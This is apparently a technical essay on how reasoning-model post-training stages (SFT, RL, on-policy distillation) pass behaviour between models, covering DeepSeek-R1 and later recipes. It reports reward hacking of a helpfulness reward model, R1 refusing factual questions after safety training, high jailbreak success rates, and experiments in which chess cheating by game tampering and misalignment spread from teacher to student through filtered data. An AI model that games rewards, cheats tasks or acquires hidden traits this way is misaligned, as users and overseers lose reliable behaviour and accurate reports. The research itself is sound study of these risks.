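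Marjanović and colleagues are right. DeepSeek wrote in January 2025 that it used the new data to "retrain the DeepSeek-V3-Base model", and the section on SFT settings in the later supplement names V3-Base as the starting point for both rounds. Dev3 inherited no parameters from Dev1 or Dev2, though the names make it easy to mistake the three for successive versions of one set of weights. The first RL stage therefore affected the final model only through the text that Dev2 generated.

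### The second RL stage

In the last stage, DeepSeek trained Dev3 with 1,700 steps of RL to produce R1. It kept most of the settings from the first RL stage but lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, from 1 to 0.7. Higher temperatures made answers incoherent at this stage. Programs still checked the answers to reasoning questions. For general requests, reward models trained on ranked responses scored helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness score covered only the final summary, while the harmlessness score also covered the reasoning.

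DeepSeek used the general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400 steps. With longer training, the model learned to exploit the helpfulness reward model. In one run DeepSeek shows, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

### Weight lineage and data lineage

The final model therefore has two quite different histories. In the weight lineage, each arrow means that DeepSeek continued training the same parameters:

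> V3-Base → *SFT on 800,000 examples* → Dev3 → *1,700 steps of RL* → R1

In the main line of the data lineage, text passes from one model to another, except where RL turns Dev1 into Dev2 and Dev3 into R1:

> R1-Zero → *edited traces* → Dev1 → *RL* → Dev2 → *600,000 traces* → Dev3 → *RL* → R1

The weight lineage contains 1,700 steps of RL. The data lineage also includes the first RL stage and the 10,400 steps that made R1-Zero.

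DeepSeek-V3 also contributed to R1's training data by editing the cold-start traces, judging answers and generating some of the general examples. V3's own training had already drawn on an R1-type model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, an internal DeepSeek-R1 model generated answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems. These were accurate but too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek used SFT and RL to train an expert model for each domain that combined R1's checking and reflection with a more concise style. The expert models generated the reasoning examples for V3's SFT, and DeepSeek selected the best by rejection sampling.

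The internal model was an earlier one, so this is not circular. DeepSeek has not identified it, but *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that a preview called R1-Lite had come out in November 2024, with fewer parameters and a different base model. An R1-type model thus helped to train V3, and V3 helped to train the released R1. RL on reasoning tasks therefore reached R1's training data through V3 as well as through R1-Zero's traces.

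V3-Base did not go through V3's post-training, so that post-training did not affect the weights R1 started from. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3-Base had learned from web text that included AI output.

Researchers often compare R1 with V3, its "non-reasoning counterpart". DeepSeek found that, without the external filter it uses on its own service, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of prompts designed to defeat safety training, and V3 to 36.4%. Marjanović and colleagues also found R1 more prone to harmful output. But the two models were trained from the same base, and V3 went through its own SFT and RL, so the gap could come from R1's training, V3's, or both, and does not measure how far R1 has moved from an earlier version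 of itself.

The learning rates give a rough idea of which stage could have moved the weights most. This assumes, as in the earlier rounding example, that a typical optimiser step changes a weight by about the learning rate. Two passes over the second SFT set, in batches of 128, come to about 12,600 updates. If every update pushed a weight in the same direction, it would move about 0.35 in that SFT round, nearly 70 times as far as the 0.005 it would move in the second RL stage. In R1-Zero's much longer run, it would move about 0.03. Real updates partly cancel out, so these figures are upper limits. The SFT learning rate also began at ten times the rate DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3 from the same base.

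Outside researchers cannot easily measure how much the last stage, the second RL stage, changed the model. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, but its list of released models includes none of the Dev checkpoints. Comparing R1 with V3-Base shows only the combined effect of the second SFT round and the second RL stage.

### How much RL changed R1, from different starting points

The scores for the intermediate checkpoints are public, however, and they show how much the choice of starting point matters.

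| Checkpoint | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench, hard problems | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | 15.6 | – | 58.6 | – |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 17.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | 59.0 | 23.2 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | 74.0 | 30.4 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | 78.1 | 33.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 34.4 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

On AIME, RL added 62.3 percentage points when DeepSeek started from V3-Base, 15.0 when it started from Dev1 and 1.7 when it started from Dev3. V3-Base's score is the one from the start of R1-Zero's training. DeepSeek used the same algorithm and similar settings each time. The later runs added less because SFT had already given their starting models much of what earlier RL had produced.

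R1 scores 64.2 points higher than V3-Base. Of the training steps applied to R1's own weights, the second SFT round added 62.5 of those points, about 97%, and the final RL stage added the other 1.7. Measured alone, that RL stage hardly changed R1's mathematical ability. But the SFT examples were answers from a model trained with RL, which had itself started from the edited answers of another RL-trained model, so it would be a mistake to credit the 62.5 points to imitation of human text.

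Crediting all of these gains to RL would also go too far. V3-Base could already solve some AIME problems, and fine-tuning on a few thousand edited traces was enough to raise its score from 15.6% to 59.0%. Defenders of the small-update argument can reasonably take this as a sign that the pretrained model needed little further training to gain much of the ability. A useful test, which DeepSeek does not report, would be to fine-tune V3-Base on 600,000 good solutions written by people or by models trained without reasoning RL, and compare the result with Dev3.

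The data route also led to lower scores on some benchmarks. R1-Zero scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, while R1 scored 71.5% and 78.8%. DeepSeek acknowledges that the human-friendly rewriting may have left out some of the potential in R1-Zero's raw reasoning.

AIME scores are a crude measure of how much a model has changed. The 2024 competition had 30 problems, so 1.7 points is about half a problem. Dev3 was already near the top of the scale, and a model can change its behaviour a great deal without solving more problems.

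AlpacaEval 2.0 scores show that the last stage did change R1's behaviour. In this test, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to everyday requests with a baseline model's, and the win rate is corrected for length. R1's win rate was 25.5 points higher than Dev3's, by far the largest gain of any stage after Dev1. On ArenaHard, a similar test, the score rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Training used rewards for pleasing users only in the final 400 steps, so most of the improvement probably came from less than a quarter of a short RL run. The first RL stage, which focused on reasoning, added 15 points on AIME but fewer than 6 on AlpacaEval.

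The final stage also changed which questions the model answered. On a set of factual questions in Chinese, R1 scored 63.7%, below V3's 68.0%, largely because it refused to answer some of them. DeepSeek attributes the refusals to the safety part of RL and says R1 could have scored over 70% without it.

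## Later recipes: specialist models, merging and repeated distillation

Developers who built on R1's recipe kept its two ingredients, SFT on text written by other models and RL with checkable rewards, but changed the order and added stages. The biggest change is in how they transfer what one model learned through RL to another. By 2026 several developers were training a group of specialist models with RL and then combining them into one general model, which may itself get little RL. Any estimate of how far RL moved the general model therefore depends largely on whether it includes the specialists' training.

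### Qwen3: supervised training on top of an RL checkpoint

Alibaba trained the largest models in its Qwen3 family in four stages, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025):

1. **Cold start.** An earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote answers to a set of difficult questions. Alibaba filtered them heavily and kept the set small, to leave room for RL.
2. **Reasoning RL.** The model trained with GRPO on 3,995 questions.
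3. **Fusion.** SFT taught the model to answer either with or without a chain of thought. The reasoning examples came from the stage-two checkpoint itself, by rejection sampling.
4. **General RL.** Rules and reward models scored the model on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and using tools.

DeepSeek restarted from the base model for its second SFT round, whereas Alibaba continued from the RL checkpoint. The weights of Alibaba's finished model therefore carry updates from both of its RL stages.

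Reasoning RL raised the 235-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. The model probably started so high because it had already learned from QwQ-32B, which was itself trained with RL. After the last two stages its score was only slightly higher, at 85.7%, although one of those stages taught it to answer without a chain of thought. In that mode, the same weights score 40.1%. A measurement of drift that uses only one mode would miss any changes in the other.

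Alibaba trained its six smaller Qwen3 models differently, first on the larger models' answers and then by on-policy distillation, which took a tenth of the computing time that the four stages would have needed. This pipeline has no reward-driven stage, so these models' weight lineage contains no RL run to measure, even though their teachers had been through two.

### Specialists that write the training data

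R1's main SFT set came mostly from one RL-trained checkpoint. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, used three. *GLM-4.5* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The developers fine-tune a separate expert for each of three areas (reasoning, agent tasks and general chat) on a small set of long reasoning traces.
2. They train each expert with RL in its own area. For reasoning, they use GRPO without the KL term.
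3. The experts answer large numbers of prompts. Filters remove repetitive or truncated answers, programs check those with a definite solution, and reward models score the rest.
4. The developers train the base model on millions of the surviving examples.

A round of general RL seems to follow, starting from the combined model. The experts' weights are not used again. The final model learns what the experts gained from RL only through their text, which the developers filter. For example, the developers dropped the half of the prompts that drew the shortest responses, so the final model learned from the experts' longer answers. This improved mathematics and science results by 2 to 4%.

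The agent expert is trained in a smaller loop. When RL reaches a set number of steps or stops helping, the developers replace the original cold-start data with the RL-trained model's responses, train a new SFT model on them and resume RL on harder tasks. Each RL run after the first therefore starts from a model trained to imitate the model from the previous run.

### Teachers that score the student's own text

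SFT on a specialist's answers has a weakness. The student learns from text it did not write, and gets no practice at recovering when its own writing goes off course. On-policy distillation trains it on its own text. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives a version with several teachers, which Xiaomi used for a model with 309 billion parameters. After SFT, Xiaomi trained specialists with RL in areas such as coding, search, mathematics and safety. It then trained the general model as follows:

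1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The software sends the response to the teacher for that kind of prompt.
3. The teacher writes nothing. It computes the probability it would have given to each token the student chose, in the same context.
4. The update makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

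In simplified notation, with π_θ for the student and π_T for the teacher assigned to prompt *x*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Computing this in full means comparing the two models over the whole vocabulary at every position. Xiaomi uses a cheaper estimate based only on the token the student wrote, and treats it as the advantage in an RL update:

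$$\hat{A}_t=\ln\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

In the earlier example, a model opens either by restating the problem or by calculating. If the student restates half the time and the teacher 10% of the time, restating gets an advantage of ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 and calculating gets ln(0.9/0.5) = +0.59. The student's average advantage is −0.51, which is the negative of the KL divergence of the student from the teacher.

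In ordinary RL, a KL penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, but in this distillation step, minimizing the KL pulls the student toward teachers that RL has already changed. A distillation loss close to zero shows that the student matches its teachers on the training prompts, but it doesn't measure how far the student has moved from its base model.

The reward-based estimate of less than one bit per 10,000 tokens does not apply to this stage either, because the teacher supplies a signal at every token. The information argument may still limit each teacher, which can arguably pass on no more from RL than it learned from its own rewards, but every additional specialist adds what it learned in another RL run.

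By default Xiaomi also adds an ordinary reward to the teacher's signal, so the stage is partly RL. The student matched or beat its best teacher on most tests. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, slightly above the teacher's 93.9%. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, it rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, slightly below the teacher's 74.2%. On a creative-writing test, where the best available teacher was the student's own starting checkpoint, the score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

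A teacher of that kind can serve as an anchor. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes how the later MiMo-V2.5 includes a frozen copy of the student among its teachers, for prompts where the other teachers would push the student toward unfamiliar outputs. The anchor limits how far the model moves from its state at the start of distillation, which comes after SFT. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi's own specialist checkpoints generated the SFT responses. Xiaomi also proposes sending distilled students back into RL to become the next generation's teachers, which would lengthen the data lineage with each generation.

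### How DeepSeek and others merge specialists

DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It kept most of the pipeline of the previous model, V3.2, but replaced the RL stage that mixed all domains with on-policy distillation. First it trained specialists by SFT and GRPO. For tasks that a program cannot check, the network in training also acted as the judge, working from written rubrics, and RL improved its judging along with its answers. More than ten of the resulting specialists then taught one student, with the loss

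$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist *i* and $w_i$ its weight. DeepSeek found the single-token estimate noisy and often unstable, so it computes the KL over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that ignoring the tokens the student did not choose may do more damage when many specialists have to fit into one model.

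In describing this stage, DeepSeek does not name the checkpoint from which the student starts. If it is an SFT model that has had no RL, the finished V4's own weights were never trained with reward-driven RL, and there would again be no checkpoints from before and after RL to compare. More than ten RL runs would still have strongly influenced its behaviour.

The method spread quickly. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (July 2026) describes merging twelve specialists into a 250-billion-parameter model. Each prompt goes to one teacher, and the only objective is the KL from that teacher. *Micius-Flash* (November 2026) uses four teachers and reverses the direction to KL(teacher‖student), computed over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, with all other tokens grouped into one category.

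Teachers and students seem to need a common origin. *MOPD* (2026) compares teachers for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training was smooth with teachers that RL had produced from the student's starting point. It became unstable when the researchers replaced the mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a stronger model with a different distribution. With a version of the loss that used only the most likely tokens, training collapsed around step 18, and two benchmark scores fell from about 52 and 65 to below 1. Alibaba had successfully distilled from the same large model, perhaps because its students first learned from their teachers' text.

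This result gives some support to the small-update argument, because it suggests that specialists trained in separate RL runs stay close enough to one another to merge. But they all start from a checkpoint that has already been through SFT, so their closeness to one another is not evidence that they are close to the base model.

Distillation can also make the measured change smaller. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) trained small reasoning models on one fixed batch of their own answers for dozens of steps, instead of the usual four or so. This raised mathematics scores quickly but moved the models far from where they began. They then distilled the result back into the starting model while limiting the KL divergence from it. The student matched or beat the teacher with a much smaller divergence. Much of the teacher's drift evidently did not improve its mathematics,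 which fits the view that better reasoning needs only a small change. It also means that we can't infer from a student's low KL how far its teacher had drifted.

### Distillation as a repair between RL stages

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, a 30-billion-parameter model, puts distillation in the middle of a series of RL runs. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, give this order:

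> SFT → *RL on following instructions (about 180 steps)* → *RL on science questions, tool use and structured output (about 70)* → *on-policy distillation (40–50)* → *RL on human preferences (about 30)* → *RL on long documents (about 30)* → *RL on competitive programming* → *RL on software engineering*

NVIDIA added the distillation stage because scores on some tests slipped as the model moved through different kinds of RL. For example, training on checkable rewards often shortened the model's reasoning, which can hurt its performance in mathematics. All three teachers came from NVIDIA's own pipeline. The mathematics teacher was the SFT checkpoint from before any RL, so distillation on mathematics prompts pulled the model back toward an earlier state. The number of stages in a recipe is therefore a poor guide to how far training has moved the model overall, because one stage can partly undo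 another.

Distillation was also faster than RL on human preferences. It raised the score on a set of hard user requests from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while RL had reached 80.7 after 160. That comparison leaves out the teacher's own training, which included RL on human preferences.

The order of the stages matters too. In the first version, described in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA trained on human preferences before instruction-following. It later reversed the order because training on strict instructions can lower human-preference scores, while training on preferences hardly affects instruction-following. Two models could go through the same kinds of RL in a different order, each with the same small KL, and end up behaving differently.

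The RL runs with step counts in the diagram, plus the 40–50 steps of the first software-engineering run, total about 360 steps at most. They could move a weight by at most about 0.001, using the rough upper limit applied earlier to R1. That is a fifth of the limit for R1's last stage. The SFT sets contain about 26 million examples, more than 30 times as many as R1's main set. Eight outside models generated most of these examples, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, several Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes as a high-compute variant of V3.2. If Nemotron-Cascade 2 is far from its base model, SFT on these models' answers is the most likely cause.

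After SFT, Zhipu trained GLM-5 with RL on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general quality. *GLM-5* (2026) warns that optimising for one goal after another can cause "cumulative degradation of previously acquired capabilities". To repair this, the final stage distils from checkpoints saved in earlier stages, using each as a teacher on prompts from its own training. Two developers have now found that side effects build up across stages seriously enough to need a separate stage to repair them. Both were tracking capabilities, and neither account shows whether dispositions such as honesty also degraded, or whether distillation restored them.

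### The recipes compared

The table counts models that wrote training text or acted as distillation teachers. It leaves out models that only graded answers or picked questions, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which Zhipu used to find problems that were hard but solvable.

| Recipe | Last RL stage starts from | RL-trained models in the data lineage | KL penalty in RL | Public checkpoints between base and final model |
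|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, largest models | SFT on top of the reasoning-RL checkpoint | 2: QwQ-32B and its own reasoning-RL checkpoint | Not stated | None known |
| GLM-4.5 | Apparently the base model after SFT on the experts' data | At least 3 experts | None | None known |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SFT checkpoint; the last stage mixes rewards with distillation | Specialists in at least 6 areas | None stated; a copy of the student can be a teacher | None known |
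| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | The previous RL checkpoint | 2 of its own teachers, plus 8 outside models | 0.03 for human preferences, otherwise none | None listed; SFT and RL data are public |
| GLM-5 | Agent-RL checkpoint; distillation follows | At least 2 earlier checkpoints, plus experts used for SFT data | None for reasoning | None known |
| DeepSeek-V4 | For each specialist, its own SFT checkpoint; the final model has distillation instead | More than 10 | Not stated | None known |

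The counts are minimums because they leave out the models used to train each outside model. For example, Qwen3-32B generated some of the tool-use examples for Nemotron-Cascade 2, and had itself been trained on output from QwQ-32B. A complete record of the models that contributed to a 2026 model would have to cover several companies, and some of that information is unpublished.

None of these recipes starts its last RL stage from a base model, and where developers state a KL coefficient, it is usually zero.

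### What outsiders can check

Olmo 3 is the clearest exception to the last column. The model page for *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO* lists checkpoints for both reasoning models from the same four stages as the Instruct model described earlier. The Allen Institute has also released the training data, code and logs, according to *Olmo 3*. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore measure each stage separately. But Olmo 3's chain is short, with RL only at the end and no specialists to merge, so the results may not apply to a model like DeepSeek-V4.

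Outsiders can partly check Nemotron-Cascade 2 because NVIDIA has published the final weights and both sets of training data. A well-funded group could rerun SFT to get a rough copy of the missing checkpoint. For the other recipes in the table, outsiders can at best measure the combined effect of every stage by comparing the finished model with its base, if the developer has released the base.

Developers of closed models disclose less. The system cards for their releases typically name broad methods, such as RL from human feedback, and report tests of the finished model. They do not normally give the order of the stages or the KL coefficients, or name the models that wrote the training data. Anthropic has stated that its post-training grew substantially during 2025, without saying by how much. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) gives the order of stages for one small model: SFT, then on-policy distillation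 from the larger Muse Spark, then RL. RL consistently produced better results after distillation than it did directly after SFT. The account of these stages does not explain how Muse Spark was trained, so readers cannot work out how much RL is in Muse Glimmer's data lineage.

Nobody can tell from a chat interface alone whether a closed model went through one long series of RL runs or came from a base model retrained on an RL model's answers. Computing the KL divergence between two models requires the probabilities that both give to the same text, and companies rarely offer access to their base models or intermediate checkpoints. The companies could calculate and publish each stage's divergence from the base model without releasing any weights.

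## What distillation and rejection sampling pass from one stage to the next

DeepSeek's second SFT round trained V3-Base, which had been through no RL, on about 600,000 traces from a model that had. In this way, SFT on model-written text can pass behaviour learned by RL to weights that no reward has ever updated. How much it passes on depends first on which model wrote the text. Training a checkpoint on its own answers, filtered for correctness, can move it only so far, but this limit doesn't apply when the answers come from another model.

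### Filtering a model's own answers

Fine-tuning a checkpoint on its own correct answers ideally produces the closest perfect policy described earlier, *q\**, which keeps those answers in their old proportions and gives no wrong ones. If the checkpoint was right with probability *P*, each correct answer becomes 1/*P* times as probable, and the new policy's KL divergence from the checkpoint is ln(1/*P*) nats per response. This is 0.69 nats (one bit) for a pass rate of one half and 2.77 nats for one in sixteen. Stricter filters increase the divergence. If half of the answers are correct and 60% of those are also readable, a filter that requires both keeps 30% of answers and gives a divergence of 1.20 nats. Keeping only the highest-scoring of *N* answers gives at most ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, or about 1.84 nats for *N* = 16.

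These amounts are small compared with the RL run on medical questions described earlier, which moved the model by 71 nats over an illustrative response of 1,000 tokens. Filtering for correct answers would move a model that far only if it started out succeeding about once in 10³¹ attempts, so most of the change in that run was probably not needed to get the answers right.

The same calculation limits how much more common any habit can become. No answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/*P*, where *P* is the pass rate, so a habit that shows up in 1% of answers can rise to at most 2% when the pass rate is one half and 16% when it is one in sixteen. This keeps habits from spreading much when the model usually succeeds, but it offers little protection on hard problems, where a rare trick for fooling the tests may account for most of the passes.

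Real fine-tuning often falls short of the ideal because the developer has a finite set of samples and usually trains on it more than once. The model can memorise particular answers, and its behaviour can also change on prompts that the filter never covered. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per question from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. After this training on an arithmetic puzzle, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 25 points of accuracy on other tasks and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost nearly 20. Neither model lost more than a point after GRPO on the same puzzle.

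In tests on two Qwen models, the researchers found little or no forgetting when they sampled fresh answers at the start of each pass. They point out that several rounds of this procedure amount to approximately on-policy RL, which makes filtered imitation harder to distinguish from RL.

### When another model wrote the answers

If the correct answers come from a teacher, ln(1/*P*) is only the minimum KL divergence needed to match them. The identity given earlier for RL adds a second term, KL(*q*‖*q\**), which has no upper bound and measures how much the teacher's correct answers, *q*, differ from the student's own, *q\**.

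Suppose the teacher and student both get every question right, so filtering for correct answers removes nothing. If the teacher always begins by listing possible mistakes, and the student does so once in 10,000 answers, then training the student to match the teacher gives it a KL divergence of at least 9.2 nats from its starting point. There is also no longer a cap on how much more common a habit can become, so a single SFT stage can take one from almost never appearing to always appearing.

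The term "rejection sampling" is used both when a model is trained on its own filtered answers and when a different model is trained on them. Alibaba sampled the reasoning examples in Qwen3's third stage from the RL checkpoint that it then continued training, so the bound applies to them in the ideal case. DeepSeek sampled from Dev2 but trained V3-Base. The filter made only a modest change to Dev2's answers, but the data differed from V3-Base's own answers by that change plus whatever Dev2 had learned from its cold start and RL.

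### Whether distillation adds abilities

In principle, then, a teacher can change a student model a great deal. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem to test whether students gain new abilities. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

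RL-trained models solved more problems than the models they started from when both had one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one RL run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

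The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems to check whether the base models had just guessed luckily. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems. They concluded that RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce.

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's traces, and the resulting model's success rate stayed well above the original's even when each model had many attempts at a problem. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that distillation gives the student new ways of reasoning. But the comparison involves only one student, whose teacher has almost 100 times as many parameters.

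The comparisons also start from different kinds of model. The main mathematics comparisons began with base models, but one of the coding comparisons used DeepCoder-14B, which began as a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. That "original" model had already learned from an RL-trained teacher, so even if later RL stayed within its range, the result could still be outside the range of the pretrained model.

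Other researchers dispute the claim about RL itself. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, and NVIDIA researchers have reported tasks that a small model never solved before prolonged RL and always solved afterwards. Neither side can easily prove its case by counting attempts. In the earlier example of a 20-step problem, the model could already do each step before RL, but it would still fail any test with a practical number of attempts.

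### Old mechanisms and new ones

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked inside the models instead. They compared nine reasoning models with their bases by trying to rebuild each reasoning model from its base:

1. They recorded the reasoning model's internal activations sentence by sentence and sorted them into 5 to 15 categories, which correspond to moves such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
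2. For each category, they searched for a steering vector, a direction that makes the base model reason in that way when added to its activations.
3. They let the base model write. Where the two models would have chosen different tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

If this hybrid performs as well as the reasoning model, the base model already had the necessary reasoning skills and lacked only the ability to tell when to use them. The hybrids closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and reasoning models for four models trained by RL directly from a base, and 11% for four models distilled from R1.

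The comparison at 32 billion parameters is the cleanest, because both trained models start from the same base and improve on it by nearly the same amount. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the base scored about 61%. The RL-trained model scored 95.8% and its hybrid 81.8%, while the distilled model scored 97.5% and its hybrid only 66.4%.

Control experiments suggest that the vectors contribute to the recovery. In two of the RL pairs, choosing a category at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20 and 28%, and using random directions left the hybrid worse than the base model. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could also mean that their search missed the right vectors. Their categories also lean heavily toward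 mathematics.

QwQ-32B, which was trained with SFT on reasoning traces and then RL, behaved like the distilled models, with about 20% recovery. Finished reasoning models are usually trained in a similar way. The finding that RL reuses the base model's existing capabilities comes from models that skipped SFT, so it cannot be assumed to hold for a full pipeline.

A mechanism that is new to the student need not come from the teacher's RL, though. R1 is far larger than the students in these two studies, which had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and it may have learned many of these mechanisms in its own pretraining, more than a small model could. Consistent with this, recovery was close to zero for the two smallest distilled models and roughly 15–20% for the two largest, which suggests that larger base models already have more of the mechanisms that distillation from R1 would add. If RL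 mainly changes when a model uses its mechanisms, most of the new ones in R1's traces must have come from somewhere other than RL.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Both studies measured mathematical or coding ability. Experiments on "subliminal learning" deal more directly with dispositions and whether filtering can prevent a student model from acquiring them.

Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, instructed a teacher model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a student on them without the instructions. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a replication on a seven-billion-parameter model in which the student chose "cat" in 91.1% of responses,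 compared with 2.9% for a student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

The transfer worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but failed from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If the two models start from the same weights and the teacher has moved slightly in some direction, under certain conditions a training step that imitates any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student partly in that direction, even if the outputs are unrelated to the trait.

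An animal preference is a simple trait, which a one-line instruction can also produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried harder ones, with teacher and student again from the same base:

| What the teacher had learned | What the student trained on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To count letters in a phrase (95.2% accuracy) | The teacher's answers to everyday instructions | Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8% |
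| To answer in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number sequences | French in 23.5% of answers to female names and none to male names |
| To cheat at chess by tampering with the game | Number sequences | Cheating attempts in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% |
| To predict the outputs of a small random neural network | Word lists and everyday answers | The student explained 38% of the variation in the outputs; the teacher explained 92% |

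The chess result is the most relevant to the small-update argument because people fear RL will teach this kind of cheating. However, the researchers made the teacher cheat by steering its activations, and the experiment used no reward-trained model. Students also consistently fell short of their teachers. For the random network, transfer depended on training the student on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained only on the words the teacher produced learned the answer format but did no better than guessing the average.

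Later work found the effect less reliable than early results suggested. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student model named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as its training ("You are ChatGPT…"), but in only 0.9% when the test used Qwen's default instruction.

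*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for this. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, and the student learns roughly the same shift because it helps predict the teacher's numbers. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the transfer almost vanished. Different models represent the same trait in different directions, so one model's numbers do little to pass the trait to another. These researchers too found subliminal learning only with LoRA-style training.

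Two of these limits do not always hold. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, and also between models with different starting weights, though the latter was far weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any comparable control, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19% and less than one percentage point.

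On-policy distillation removed much of the advantage that a shared base model gives to the transfer of preferences. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, although Tang and colleagues had screened the text for any mention of the animal. When they also excluded animal names from the probabilities used in distillation, transfer fell sharply, and it almost disappeared from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one. The signal was therefore partly in the probabilities the teacher gave to words that did not appear in the text. DeepSeek-V4's distillation compares student and teacher over the whole vocabulary, so filtering the text would not remove such a signal.

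Filtering does not reliably keep more serious traits from passing to the student either. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a deliberately misaligned teacher and a filter that discarded 15–20% of the samples during on-policy distillation. After three passes, the student was as misaligned as one trained without the filter.

R1's shared base is a concern because Dev2 and Dev3 both descend from V3-Base, and hidden transfer through sampled text is strongest between models with the same starting weights. Most of Nemotron-Cascade 2's outside teachers don't share starting weights with it. But the strong results come from small models or LoRA training, and nobody has shown how large the effect is in a full-scale SFT round on reasoning traces. In such a round, the ordinary transfer of visible habits probably matters more. A long trace shows how the model that wrote it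 handles doubt, shortcuts and instructions, and a filter for correct answers keeps any such habit that doesn't make the answer wrong.

### Fine-tuning on traces from an RL run

A teacher's traces do not always move a student far, though nothing limits how far they can. Chen and colleagues ran ordinary SFT on answers that a model had generated during a GRPO run. The resulting model improved slightly less on the target task than the RL-trained model and forgot only slightly more.

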